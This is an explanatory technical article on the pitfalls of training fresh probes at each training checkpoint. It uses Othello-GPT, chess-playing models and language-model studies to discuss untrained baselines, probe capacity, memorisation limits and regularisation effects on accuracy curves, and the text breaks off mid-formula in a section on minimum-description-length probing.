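# Pitfalls of training fresh probes at every training checkpoint

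## What does a new probe at every checkpoint measure?

Checkpoint probing is a method for finding when, during training, a neural network comes to represent some fact about its input. The network's weights, the adjustable numbers it uses to compute its output, start at random values and change a little at each training step. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that researchers save at a known step. Given an input, a network with those weights computes vectors of numbers at each layer before producing its output. These vectors are called activations or, in many papers, hidden states.

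Nobody can read a fact off several hundred raw numbers by eye. Researchers therefore train a second, much smaller model, called a probe, to predict the fact from the activations, and they leave the network's own weights alone while they do it. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the linear version of the tool in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). In the simplest case the label $y$ is yes or no, for instance whether a certain square of a game board holds a disc. If $h$ is the activation vector, a logistic probe computes

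$$p(y=1\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

and learns only $w$, which has one weight for each entry of $h$, and the offset $b$. Training adjusts both so that the average of $-\log p(\text{correct label})$ over the labelled examples is as small as possible. Geometrically, this places a flat boundary in the space of activations, with as many "yes" cases as possible on one side. For three or more classes the probe computes one weighted sum per class, and a function called softmax turns the sums into probabilities that add up to one.

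A nonlinear probe has its own hidden layer. The usual form is $\mathrm{softmax}(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 h))$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This probe can recover labels that no flat boundary separates, but it can also do more of the computation itself.

### Othello-GPT

Board games suit this kind of study because the true position is known after every move. The standard example is Othello-GPT, a network that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained on transcripts of Othello games in *Emergent World Representations* (2022).

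Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Four discs occupy the central squares at the start, and black moves first. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. The game ends when neither player can move. A filled square stays filled, but its colour may change many times, sometimes because of a move on the far side of the board.

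The network's vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that remains to play on, and a game is a sequence of at most 60 tokens. The network's only input is this sequence, which contains no board, colours or rules, and nothing to indicate that C4 is next to B4. Li and colleagues trained the network only to predict the next move, using 20 million games of random legal moves. The architecture is a small relative of the GPT language models, with eight layers, activation vectors of 512 numbers and about 25 million weights.

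The network's top prediction was an illegal move 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time afterwards. Memorising whole games cannot explain this improvement. When Li and colleagues withheld every training game that opened with C5, a quarter of the possible games, the error rate on normal games rose only to 0.02%. Since legality depends on which colour sits where, it is reasonable to guess that the network keeps track of the board in some form. The board is the world state here, the hidden situation that the sequence of moves describes.

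Li and colleagues probed the finished network and, for comparison, an untrained copy. To find out when the network began to represent the board, one has to apply their probe to the checkpoints in between.

### The procedure

The work begins with deciding when to save checkpoints during training. Networks tend to change fastest at the start, so many researchers space the early checkpoints closely. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, saved a copy of each small network every 100 steps for the first 10,000 steps and less often after that. Step 0 belongs in the set as the untrained baseline.

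Next, the researcher runs the same collection of games through every checkpoint and records the activation vector at a chosen layer after each move. A program replays the moves to get the correct contents of all 64 squares. Each checkpoint then has a table that pairs each activation vector with its label, the true board. The games and labels are the same in every table, so only the activations differ.

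The researcher then fits a new probe to each table. *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of networks trained on several variants of the game, uses a typical method. It fits 64 separate linear classifiers, one per square, using 100,000 games that were not used to train the network. Each classifier maps 512 numbers to three classes, so the probe has 98,304 weights in total, not counting any offsets. Training stops after ten passes through the data, or earlier if accuracy on a validation fifth of the games stops improving. At the next checkpoint, the researcher discards these weights and starts again.

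A probe has to be scored on examples it was not trained on, because a probe with this many weights can memorise some of its training set. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested on 1,000 held-out games. Li and colleagues instead split individual pairs of activation and square at random, with four fifths for training and one fifth for scoring. Holding out whole games is safer, because a random split of pairs can put neighbouring positions from one game in both sets.

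The last step is a plot of held-out accuracy against training step. From it the researcher reads an onset, the first checkpoint at which accuracy passes a stated threshold:

$$t_{\text{onset}}=\min\{t : A(t)\ge\tau\}$$

where $A(t)$ is the accuracy at step $t$ and $\tau$ is the threshold. There are relatives of this rule. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, report the number of updates that a network needs to reach 90, 95 or 97% of the best score it ever attains, which makes the date depend on the end of the curve as well as its beginning.

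### A new reader at every point

Each point on the plot comes from a newly trained probe, so the curve does not track one fixed probe as the model changes. Let $h_t(x)$ be the activations of checkpoint $t$ on input $x$, and let $G$ be the family of probes under consideration, such as all linear probes. At each checkpoint, training selects the probe $g_t$ in $G$ that best fits $h_t$, and the plot shows its accuracy, $A(t)$. With ample data and a good optimiser, $A(t)$ is roughly the best accuracy that any probe in $G$ could reach at that checkpoint. The probes at steps 1,000 and 2,000 belong to the same family but may have no weights in common.

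A little algebra shows how much this can conceal. Suppose that between two checkpoints every activation vector changes by the same invertible matrix $M$, so that $h' = Mh$. The old weights $w$ will in general give nonsense on the new vectors. But the weights $w' = (M^{-1})^{\top}w$ satisfy

$$w'\cdot h' = w\cdot h$$

for every input, and refitting is free to find them. The best attainable accuracy is the same at both checkpoints, and the curve runs flat through a change that has moved every direction in the space. (Regularisation, or a training run too short to converge, can spoil the exact equality.) A fixed probe, fitted once and then applied unchanged to other checkpoints, would register the move.

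A rise in the curve is also ambiguous. The network may have computed more of the board, or it may have rearranged information it already held into a form that this family of probes can decode. The score always depends on the activations, the probe family and the labels together. Results from Othello-GPT show how much it can change with the probe family and labels while the network's weights stay fixed. Li and colleagues trained probes on the seventh layer of the finished network to classify each square as black, white or empty. Their linear probes got 22.2% of squares wrong, and their nonlinear probes only 1.7%. Nanda and colleagues later reached 99.6% accuracy with linear probes on the same network by relabelling the discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

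### What people conclude from the curve

Suppose the accuracy of a linear probe on Othello-GPT climbs steeply around some training step and then levels off near 100%. A paper might conclude that the network "learned the board" at that step. That phrase covers at least three claims, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The curve is direct evidence for the modest claim that a linear probe can recover the board from the activations, since a probe fitted on some games predicts the squares in others. The claim needs to specify a linear probe because the list of moves completely determines the board. Any activations that preserve the moves therefore contain the board in principle, and a sufficiently powerful probe could compute it by replaying the game. Recovery also doesn't necessarily result from training, since a probe can recover part of the board from an untrained network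 too.

A stronger claim is that the network holds the board in a simple form that persists through training. A linear probe's success supports simplicity, at least in the sense that weighted sums are enough to read the board. But a flat curve doesn't establish persistence. As the algebra above shows, the representation could change direction at every checkpoint and still produce a flat curve, as long as it stays linearly readable each time.

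Probe accuracy, however high, does not establish that the network uses the board to choose its moves, which is the claim most readers will take away. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, concludes that probing and similar methods mainly reveal what can be decoded from a representation, and leave open whether the model uses it. Evidence of use has to come from a causal check, in which researchers edit the activations and see whether the predicted moves change to match. Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues both did this successfully, but on the finished network, so their results do not show when in training the network began to use the board.

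### From 2018 to 2026

Doubts about this method date back to its first use on language models. Saphra and Lopez (2018) described their paper, *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, as the first study of how neural language models learn over time. They trained a two-layer recurrent network on Wikipedia for 50 epochs and, after each epoch, fitted classifiers for word categories, such as part of speech, to its activations. The resulting curves were nearly flat, even though the network's predictions improved and its activations changed considerably over the same period. Saphra and Lopez judged such classifiers "ineffective for understanding learning dynamics" and instead measured the correlation between the network's activations and those of separately trained taggers. They worried, among other things, that a classifier with enough examples can memorise which category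 goes with which word.

Liu and colleagues repeated the pretraining of RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in masked words, and saved about 62 checkpoints. At each one, they trained linear classifiers to predict linguistic labels. They also ran tests that added no trained parameters, such as checking whether the model scored a grammatical sentence above an ungrammatical one. On the classifier tasks, 97% of the improvement came within the first fifth of training. Most of the grammar tests without added parameters showed a similarly fast pattern, which is reassuring because they have no classifier whose own learning could explain it. The model learned facts and common sense more slowly.

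*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), by Thomas McGrath and colleagues, probed AlphaZero's network for human chess concepts at every layer and throughout training, and displayed the results as "what-when-where plots".

*Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) fitted a separate linear classifier to each of 32 layers at 360 public checkpoints of a language model with seven billion parameters. This required 11,520 classifiers for each of five properties, including truthfulness and toxicity. The classifiers' accuracy rose early in training and then fluctuated.

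By 2026, researchers could study checkpoints this way without training a model themselves, because public suites such as Pythia and OLMo include intermediate checkpoints. Fresh probes are now a routine tool for analysing them, but their old weakness remains. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) fitted linear probes to 37 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter OLMo model, 1,000 steps apart, to separate sentences with morally loaded words from neutral ones. Mean accuracy reached about 95% by step 4,000 and barely changed over the remaining 32,000 steps. The reported onset was step 1,000, the first checkpoint after the untrained one, so it shows only that the crossing occurred somewhere in the first thousand steps. To address the plateau, Reblitz-Richardson also measured how much random noise in the activations brings the same probe's accuracy below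 60%.

Other recent work examines the gap between what a probe can recover and what the network can do. Billa fitted logistic probes for the correct answer to arithmetic and sorting problems, and found checkpoints at which the probe could extract an answer that the network did not yet produce. Billa used 200 examples per task and held out 40 of them for testing, so a single test example shifts the score by 2.5 percentage points. This is fine enough to detect a large gap, but less adequate for determining precisely when the gap began.

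*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between "available" and "natively expressed" information at 32 Pythia checkpoints. Information is "available" when a linear probe can decode it from the final activations. It is "natively expressed" when the network's own readout, the last matrix that turns activations into scores for each possible next word, scores the correct answer above the incorrect one. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 scores "is" above "are". When the readout from the end of training is applied to the same activations, "are" scores higher. The early activations could already support the right answer, but the readout had not yet learned to use them.

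## Why can a probe read world state from an untrained network?

The first point on a checkpoint curve comes from a network with random weights, yet a probe trained on it usually scores well above chance. Random weights scramble the input without destroying it, and some facts about the board depend so simply on the moves that a linear probe can still recover them.

### What random weights pass on

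A GPT-style network first looks up two vectors for each token, one for the token's identity and one for its position in the sequence, and adds them. Before training, both vectors are random. But the token C4 gets the same identity vector every time it occurs, and no other token gets that one, so the vector still identifies C4.

Each layer then brings in information from earlier tokens through attention, which takes a weighted average over the current token and all those before it. The weights depend on products of activations. The network's initial parameters are typically small, so these products are close to zero and the weights are nearly equal. Untrained attention is therefore close to a plain average of the moves so far.

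Let $e_s$ be the identity vector of square $s$, $p_i$ the vector for position $i$, and $V$ the random matrix that attention applies to each token before averaging. After moves $m_1,\dots,m_t$, the activation is roughly

$$h_t \approx e_{m_t}+p_t+\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}V\,(e_{m_i}+p_i)$$

In Othello nobody plays the same square twice, so the identity part of the sum is $\sum_s u_s V e_s$, where $u_s$ is 1 if someone has played on square $s$ and 0 otherwise. To recover $u_s$, a linear probe needs weights $w$ whose dot product with $Ve_s$ is 1 and whose dot product with every other vector in the formula is 0. The formula contains at most 240 vectors (60 squares and 60 positions, each with and without $V$). In a space of 512 dimensions, 240 random vectors are almost certainly linearly independent, so these weights exist. The probe then outputs $1/t$ for a played square and 0 for an unplayed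 one, and any cutoff between 0 and 1/60 separates the two.

Real networks also rescale their activations and pass them through a nonlinear block in every layer. The formula leaves both out, so an actual probe will do somewhat worse than the formula predicts.

The same formula shows why the probe can't easily recover disc colour. Move identities and positions enter the average separately, so the average does not preserve which move came when. Two games that fill the same squares in different orders, with the same last move, produce the same $h_t$, even if the discs have different colours. Colour depends on the order of play, and near-uniform averaging discards most of that order.

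### The occupancy calculation

This makes it possible to predict the score of a probe on untrained Othello-GPT. After move $t$ the board has $4+t$ discs and $60-t$ empty squares. Suppose a probe identifies every empty square correctly and guesses the colour of each disc with a coin toss. Its expected score is

$$\frac{(60-t)+\tfrac12(4+t)}{64}=\frac{62-t/2}{64}$$

Averaged over a 60-move game this is 73.0%, or an error rate of 27.0%.

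Li and colleagues trained linear probes on an untrained network and found that they got 26.7% of squares wrong at the first layer, with the error rising steadily to 28.9% at the eighth. Nonlinear probes did slightly better, at 25.4 to 26.4%. A probe that calls every square empty gets 52.95% wrong. (A footnote in the paper gives this error rate as 47%, which is closer to the share such a probe gets right.) Li and colleagues also observed that whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the input, so they did not probe for it separately.

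The agreement with the calculation doesn't prove that an untrained network yields occupancy and nothing more, because a probe can beat the coin toss without tracking the board. Whoever has just moved has added a disc and turned over at least one more. If $D_i$ is the lead in discs of the player who made move $i$, and that move turns over $k$ discs, then

$$D_i=-D_{i-1}+1+2k$$

as long as the players alternate. Two successive leads therefore add up to at least 3, and the player who has just moved is ahead by at least 1.5 discs on average. A probe that assigns every disc to that player gains at least 0.75 squares per board, which brings the error down to 25.8% or lower. It only needs to know whose turn it was, and the position vector supplies this, since black makes the odd-numbered moves unless someone has had to pass. With the player-relative labels of Nanda and colleagues, it doesn't even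 need that, because it can always answer "opponent's". An untrained score a point or so above 73% is thus no sign of a hidden board.

The baseline also falls over the course of a game. The formula gives 96% after the first move, 81% after the twentieth, 66% after the fortieth and 50% at the end. If a researcher probed only the first ten moves of each game, a probe of this kind would start at about 93%, which is above a 90% threshold before the network was trained at all.

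A board-like map in a probe's weights is weak evidence of a board-like map in the network. Li and colleagues projected the probe's weight vector for each square down to a few dimensions and connected the squares that are neighbours on the board. For the untrained network, this produced a somewhat jumbled version of the board's grid. Some of that order could come from the labels used to train the probe, because neighbouring squares have related labels in real games.

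### Chess, where pieces leave their squares

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, found a similar baseline in chess, where the occupancy argument does not apply directly. Karvonen trained networks with 8 and 16 layers to predict the next character in written records of 16 million human games. Linear probes sorted each square into one of 13 classes (empty, or one of six kinds of piece on either side). The best probes got 99.1% of squares right on the 8-layer network and 99.6% on the 16-layer one, compared with 75.0% and 74.7% on randomly initialised copies.

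In chess a square can empty again, and a network that reads single characters never receives a whole move as one token. An average over the characters so far carries little information about which letter went with which number. Much of the 75% probably comes from base rates. Half the squares are empty at the start and more become empty later, while many kings, rooks and pawns stay on their starting squares for a long time. Each square has its own probe, which can learn the square's usual occupant without using the moves. The position vectors also indicate roughly how far the game has gone. To show how much the random activations add, a study would have to report the score of always guessing each square's most common occupant.

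Karvonen also tested whether a probe could tell weak chess players (Elo below 1550) from strong ones (Elo above 2050). Accuracy was 88.6% and 90.5% on the trained networks and about 70% on the untrained ones. In the untrained networks, the skill probes became more accurate at deeper layers, which Karvonen considered worth further investigation. Linear probes on untrained Othello-GPT became less accurate with depth. Because accuracy can vary by layer even without training, each layer needs its own untrained baseline.

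### Earlier work on random encoders

Researchers in language processing found strong untrained baselines well before the board-game studies. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence one word at a time, after training on several tasks. They fitted classifiers with one hidden layer to predict each word's part of speech. Accuracy was 97.0% with the best trained network, 93.8% with an untrained one, and 89.9% from giving each word its most frequent tag without a network. On a harder task with 1,327 grammatical categories, the three figures were 93.1%, 85.4% and 71.6%.

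Their explanation was that random activations preserve the identity of nearby words, so a classifier with plenty of labelled data can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. To test this, they kept only 1% of the labelled sentences. Part-of-speech accuracy fell to 74.5% for the untrained network, below the 81.8% of the most-frequent-tag rule, while the best trained network still reached 94.8%. They also trained classifiers to identify a neighbouring word from the activations at a given word, and these were more accurate on the untrained networks than on any trained one.

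In this last result, grammar became easier to read while the exact words became harder to recover, so training can take away some of what a probe was using at step 0. The checkpoint curve for a label that depends mostly on which tokens have occurred could therefore fall even while the network is learning well.

Zhang and Bowman also found that the first layer scored better than the second on part-of-speech tagging in untrained networks, as in most trained ones. When a probe does best at a particular layer, it may be because of the architecture, which comparing with step 0 can reveal.

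A classifier can exploit random vectors that identify each word, even without a network. *EigenNoise* (Heidenreich and Williams, 2022) gave each word a fixed random vector and reached 77.1% on parts of speech, against 88.1% with GloVe vectors, which reflect how often words occur together in a large corpus. With ten words of context included on either side, the random vectors fell to 60.0%, while GloVe fell only to 85.0%. The paper cites Wieting and Kiela's earlier finding that random sentence encoders are surprisingly powerful as one reason to doubt that probing always separates learned representations from random ones. *Probing Graph Representations* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski, 2023) found a similar effect in networks that take molecules as input, where randomly initialised models encode some chemical properties as well as pretrained models do.

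### When the board is already in the input

AlphaZero's network is an extreme case because it receives the board directly. According to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, its input is an eight-by-eight grid with 119 numbers per square, which encode the current position, the previous seven positions and details such as castling rights. No layer can contain more information about the position than this input, so a rising probe curve can only mean that some chess concept has become easier to read in the form the probe requires.

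A penalty pushed most of the linear probes' weights to zero, and the probes were compared with two baselines. The first was the same kind of probe fitted to the network's input instead of its activations. The second was a probe fitted to a random number for each position instead of the concept, to check that the probe could not fit arbitrary targets.

A probe at step 0 could beat the input baseline on a concept even though the network has not been trained. The input has 7,616 numbers and each layer's output has 16,384, so even an untrained network raises the dimensionality. Random nonlinear mixtures of the input can make a concept linearly readable that was not linearly readable in the input itself.

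The curves differed widely between concepts. A probe could recover the number of pieces on either side from the input and from every layer at every stage of training, so the flat curve for that concept is uninformative about learning. Probes initially predicted the overall evaluation by Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, very poorly. Their scores started to improve substantially after 16,000 training steps and levelled off at about 128,000. Since the scores started so low, the later rise must be due to training. A second training run produced similar results, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one initialisation.

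For concepts with a yes-or-no answer, the researchers used equal numbers of positive and negative examples and plotted $2A-1$ instead of the accuracy $A$, so that on every such concept guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. This corrects for guessing but not for what a probe can read from random activations.

### Correcting for the baseline

The simplest remedy is to draw the step-0 score for the same layer as a line across the plot, but one random network doesn't show how much the baseline varies. Li and colleagues repeated their probing 100 times with different random seeds and found standard deviations of 0.1 percentage points or less. If those seeds changed only the probe's starting point and the data split, and not the network's weights, the true spread may be larger. Zhang and Bowman tested two separate random networks. At the first layer, their scores differed by about 0.1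 points on both tasks with all the labels, but by 1.1 points on the harder task with 1% of the labels. Any new random networks also have to use the original initialization scheme, since larger initial weights would make attention less uniform.

It helps even more to split the score by class. An average Othello board has 29.5 empty squares and 34.5 discs. If the probe reads occupancy perfectly and gets a fraction $c$ of the colours right, its overall accuracy is

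$$A=\frac{29.5+34.5\,c}{64}$$

An overall accuracy of 90% then corresponds to only 81% on colour. For finding when the network began to track captures, plotting $c$, which starts near 50%, is more useful than plotting $A$, which starts at 73% from occupancy alone.

Subtracting the baseline from every point can mislead, as Karvonen's scores for individual pieces show. These are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a probe's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The table gives the scores for the 8-layer network, with the gain over the baseline in absolute terms and as a share of the largest possible gain.

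| Class | Untrained | Trained | Gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's bishop | 0.480 | 0.985 | 0.505 | 97% |
| Opponent's king | 0.658 | 0.985 | 0.327 | 96% |
| Empty square | 0.821 | 0.993 | 0.172 | 96% |

Training removed nearly all of the error on both bishops and empty squares, but subtracting the untrained baseline makes the improvement on bishops look three times as large. Subtraction also distorts estimates of when learning begins. If onset were defined as a gain of 0.2 over the baseline, empty squares would never have an onset, because their score can rise by only 0.179.

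The last column uses the ratio

$$\frac{A(t)-A(0)}{1-A(0)}$$

with F1 in place of accuracy. It makes labels with different starting points easier to compare, but it magnifies noise when the baseline is high. At a baseline of 95%, an error of one point in the measured accuracy becomes an error of 20 points in the ratio. Both the ratio and the plain difference also treat the baseline as something that stays in place while training builds on top of it. Zhang and Bowman's result on neighbouring words is a reason to doubt this. A trained network may have lost part of the raw record of its input and replaced it with something it computed, in which case the gain over step 0 understates how much is new. The safest course is to show the uncorrected curve with the baseline beside it, and to choose labels that an untrained network gives a probe little help with.

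### The first steps of training

The untrained score need not be the lowest point on the curve. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found that activations can become much more alike in the first steps of training than they were at initialisation. They measured this with cosine similarity,

$$\cos(h_i,h_j)=\frac{h_i\cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert h_j\rVert}$$

which is 1 when two activation vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They gave 100 science questions to early checkpoints of four Pythia models, with between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters, had each model generate eight tokens per question, and compared the last-layer activations behind those tokens. The average similarity was between 0.4 and 0.65 at initialisation and rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. In a seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model it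 was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest checkpoint available after the start of training, and had fallen to about 0.43 by step 600.

For two vectors of equal length, raising their cosine similarity from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the distance between them by more than half. A probe then has to separate its classes using smaller differences on top of a large component that all the activations share. A fresh-probe curve might therefore dip below its step-0 value early in training and then recover. This is a conjecture, because Gopalani and Hu measured similarity and not probe accuracy. Higher similarity alone would not imply a dip, either. If the network shrank the differences without losing any of them, a refitted linear probe could recover the same labels with larger weights, unless regularisation or too little probe training kept it from finding those weights.

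The result may also apply less to probes because of the inputs used. In these early steps the models often produced the same token repeatedly, such as a line break. Each generated token becomes part of the next input, so some of the similarity may come from similar inputs. Gopalani and Hu got much the same result when they sampled tokens at random instead of always taking the most likely one, which reduces this concern but does not remove it. A probing study usually feeds every checkpoint the same varied games or sentences, so the collapse could be milder there.

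Whether a researcher sees a dip, if one occurs, depends on how closely the checkpoints are spaced. At the 1,000-step spacing of Reblitz-Richardson's study, a collapse as brief as the one in the seven-billion-parameter model would fall entirely between the first two checkpoints. With closer spacing, the first saved checkpoint after step 0 might land inside the dip. A researcher who had no untrained copy and used that checkpoint as the baseline would count the recovery as new learning, even if accuracy had only returned to its level with random weights.

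## How can a powerful probe hide the moment when structure forms?

A probe's accuracy on the untrained model depends on the probe as well as on the model's random weights. A larger probe, trained on more games, will usually score higher on the same activations. With enough size and data, it could reach 100% at step 0, and the accuracy curve would then have no rise to show when the structure formed.

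A powerful probe can hide the moment when structure forms by memorising its training labels, or by learning to work out the board from the moves that the activations preserve. Testing on held-out games exposes most memorising, but it doesn't expose a probe that has learned to compute the board, because a correct method works on new games too.

### Memorised labels

Long activation vectors make memorising easy even for a linear probe. In 1965 Thomas Cover published a way to calculate how easy. Take $N$ points in $d$ dimensions and label each one "yes" or "no" arbitrarily. Of the $2^N$ possible labelings, let $C(N,d)$ be the number that a flat boundary through the origin can separate. Now add a point. Every separable labeling of the old points extends to the new one in at least one way, and it extends in both ways exactly when a separating boundary can pass through the new point itself. Boundaries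 that have to pass through that point have one dimension fewer to turn in, so

$$C(N+1,d)=C(N,d)+C(N,d-1)$$

Starting from $C(1,d)=2$, this gives

$$C(N,d)=2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

The points must be in general position, meaning no $d$ of them lie on one flat boundary through the origin. When $N=2d$, the sum includes exactly half of the binomial coefficients, so exactly half of all labelings are separable. In the 512 dimensions of Othello-GPT, this happens at 1,024 points. An offset $b$ acts as one more dimension and raises the share to 52.5%. The separable share drops abruptly around that size. Every labeling of 512 points is separable, and so is nearly every labeling of 900, but only about one in 10,000 labelings of 1,150 points is.

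Some checkpoint studies are well below this limit. Billa used only 160 training examples per task. If the activation vectors have at least 160 entries and are in general position, a linear probe can fit any labels on those examples perfectly at every checkpoint, including step 0, so all the evidence comes from the held-out examples.

*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) derives a similar limit from information theory. A probe whose weights hold $P$ bits can store at most $P$ bits about $N$ random labels, so its training accuracy on balanced yes-no labels can exceed 50% by an amount at most proportional to $\sqrt{P/N}$. Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of about $0.59\sqrt{P/N}$ on this excess. A linear probe with 512 16-bit weights holds 8,192 bits, so on a million random labels it could beat guessing by at most about five percentage points.

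The paper infers that when a small probe reaches high training accuracy on a large dataset, the model's own parameters must contain information about the labels. This inference is too strong for board games, because the bound only covers labels that the probe has to store one by one. The moves determine the board, so a probe can instead store a rule for computing the board from them.

A probe that memorises can also pass a held-out test if the same cases occur in both the training and test sets. Othello has only 1,396 legal sequences of five opening moves, so 100,000 training games will contain practically all of them. A nonlinear probe could memorise the resulting boards even if the researcher held out whole games. Scoring the opening moves separately would reveal this.

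### Boards that the probe works out for itself

A probe may need very little machinery to finish a computation that the network has left undone. Suppose the activations at some checkpoint preserve two facts about a disc. Let $a$ be $+1$ if black placed it and $-1$ if white did. Let $b$ be $+1$ if it has changed colour an even number of times since then, and $-1$ if an odd number. The disc is now black exactly when $ab=+1$. If all four combinations are equally common, neither fact alone is correlated with the colour, and a logistic probe on $a$ and $b$ learns nothing. Two hidden ReLU units are enough to solve the problem, though, because

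$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-a-b)=|a+b|$$

is 2 when $a$ and $b$ agree and 0 when they differ. A nonlinear probe with these units scores 100% before the network has combined the two facts. If the network first combines them at step 5,000, the linear probe's curve jumps there, while the nonlinear probe's curve stays flat.

A probe needs far more than two units to replay a whole game. The nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues evidently couldn't do it from the activations of a randomly initialized network, since they still got about a quarter of the squares wrong. But the same kind of probe could still mislead at later checkpoints. Untrained attention blurs the order of the moves. If early training makes that order easier to recover, the probe may be able to work out part of the board, and its accuracy would then rise before the network has computed any of the board itself.

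A more direct check is to train the same kind of probe on the list of moves, written as 3,600 zeros and ones (60 turns by 60 squares). Any accuracy it reaches is achievable without the network. *Before the Choice* (2026), which proposes standards for studying whether language models represent what lies ahead, includes such reconstruction baselines in the definition of what it measures, because the input already constrains everything a deterministic model computes and the only open question is how the model organises that information. *Excess Separability* (2026), on detecting whether a model has seen benchmark questions in training, requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of questions.

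An accuracy curve can also flatten early because the structure formed early, not because the probe is too powerful. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports results from linear probes for 164 concepts at 61 checkpoints of a language model. Median accuracy was 0.653 on the untrained network, 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint and 0.999 at the end, so accuracy could not be used to order the checkpoints. The probes scored 0.50 with shuffled labels, which indicates that they were not succeeding by memorising. The modest untrained score suggests that the model learned most of what the probes detect before the first trained checkpoint. The probes' margin, which measures how widely they separate the two classes, still varied, with a median of 13.8 at 4.19 billion training tokens, 16.5 at 83.9 billion and 14.8 at the end.

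### Probes that date formation too late

Making the probe as weak as possible creates the opposite error. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) probed 58 checkpoints of the language model BERT in each of five training runs. On most of the nine tasks, linear probes improved steeply between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. On question answering, they stayed mostly around the 50% expected from guessing, with some improvement after 100,000 steps. The researchers attribute this to the linear probe's weakness, so the late improvement does not show when BERT acquired the information needed to answer questions.

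Too little training data has a similar effect. Let $n_\tau(t)$ be the number of labelled examples that a probe needs at checkpoint $t$ to reach the threshold $\tau$. A researcher with $N$ examples will report

$$t_{\text{onset}}(N)=\min\{t : n_\tau(t)\le N\}$$

More data can make the measured onset earlier but never later, provided that extra examples don't make the probe worse. If the network gradually makes the board easier to read, so that $n_\tau(t)$ falls from a million examples to a thousand during training, then the choice of $N$ determines which point in that decline counts as the onset.

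In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) trained probes to predict parts of speech from BERT's activations and from fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. BERT's activations should carry at least as much information about the label, because they identify the word as well as its context. Yet in six of eleven languages the probes did worse with BERT. In Turkish, with about 38,000 training words, they left 0.36 bits of uncertainty per word with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute such reversals to the finite training set. A shortage of data could also put two checkpoints in the wrong order.

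### One penalty setting, several capacities

Most probes carry a penalty on large weights to limit how closely they fit the training labels. It is natural to fix the strength of this penalty, $\lambda$, once and assume that the probes at all checkpoints are then equally powerful. They aren't, if the size of the activations changes. A linear probe with the common squared penalty minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(w\cdot h_i,\,y_i)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

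where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. (An unpenalised offset changes nothing below.) Suppose that the activations at a later checkpoint are the old ones multiplied by $s$. Substituting $v=sw$ gives

$$w\cdot(sh_i)=v\cdot h_i,\qquad \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2=\frac{\lambda}{s^2}\lVert v\rVert^2$$

so fitting the new activations with penalty $\lambda$ is the same problem as fitting the old ones with penalty $\lambda/s^2$. If the activations grow threefold, the penalty becomes nine times weaker. The curve could rise for this reason alone, without any change in how the network arranges its information. For a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, the kind that pushes most of them to zero, the factor is $s$ instead of $s^2$.

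Stopping the probe's training early causes the same problem. Under plain gradient descent, multiplying the activations by $s$ has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by $s^2$. If activations differ in scale between checkpoints, ten passes through the data can therefore get a probe much closer to its best fit at one checkpoint than at another.

Standardising the activations separately at each checkpoint removes the effect of overall scale. For each of the 512 coordinates, the researcher subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, both computed over the probe's training set. If all activations grow by a factor $s$, so do their standard deviations, and the factor cancels.

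This doesn't make the checkpoints fully equivalent. The model might encode the board in small differences between coordinates that otherwise rise and fall together. Even though each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, the probe needs large weights to read those differences, and the penalty discourages large weights. Choosing $\lambda$ on validation games at each checkpoint helps, but it also lets the probe's capacity vary along the curve. Plotting the chosen values beside the accuracy would show whether a rise in accuracy coincides with a change in the penalty.

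### Counting bits instead of errors

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed scoring a probe by the effort it needs as well as by its final accuracy. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations. Only the sender has the labels, and must transmit them in as few bits as possible. If the two share a probe that gives the correct label probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A label with probability 0.5 takes one bit, and a label with probability 0.9 takes 0.15 bits.

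The receiver doesn't start with a trained probe, so the cost of learning one has to count too. In the online code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks that end at positions $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_S=n$. The first block uses no probe and costs $\log_2 K$ bits per label when there are $K$ classes. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, and retrain. The total is

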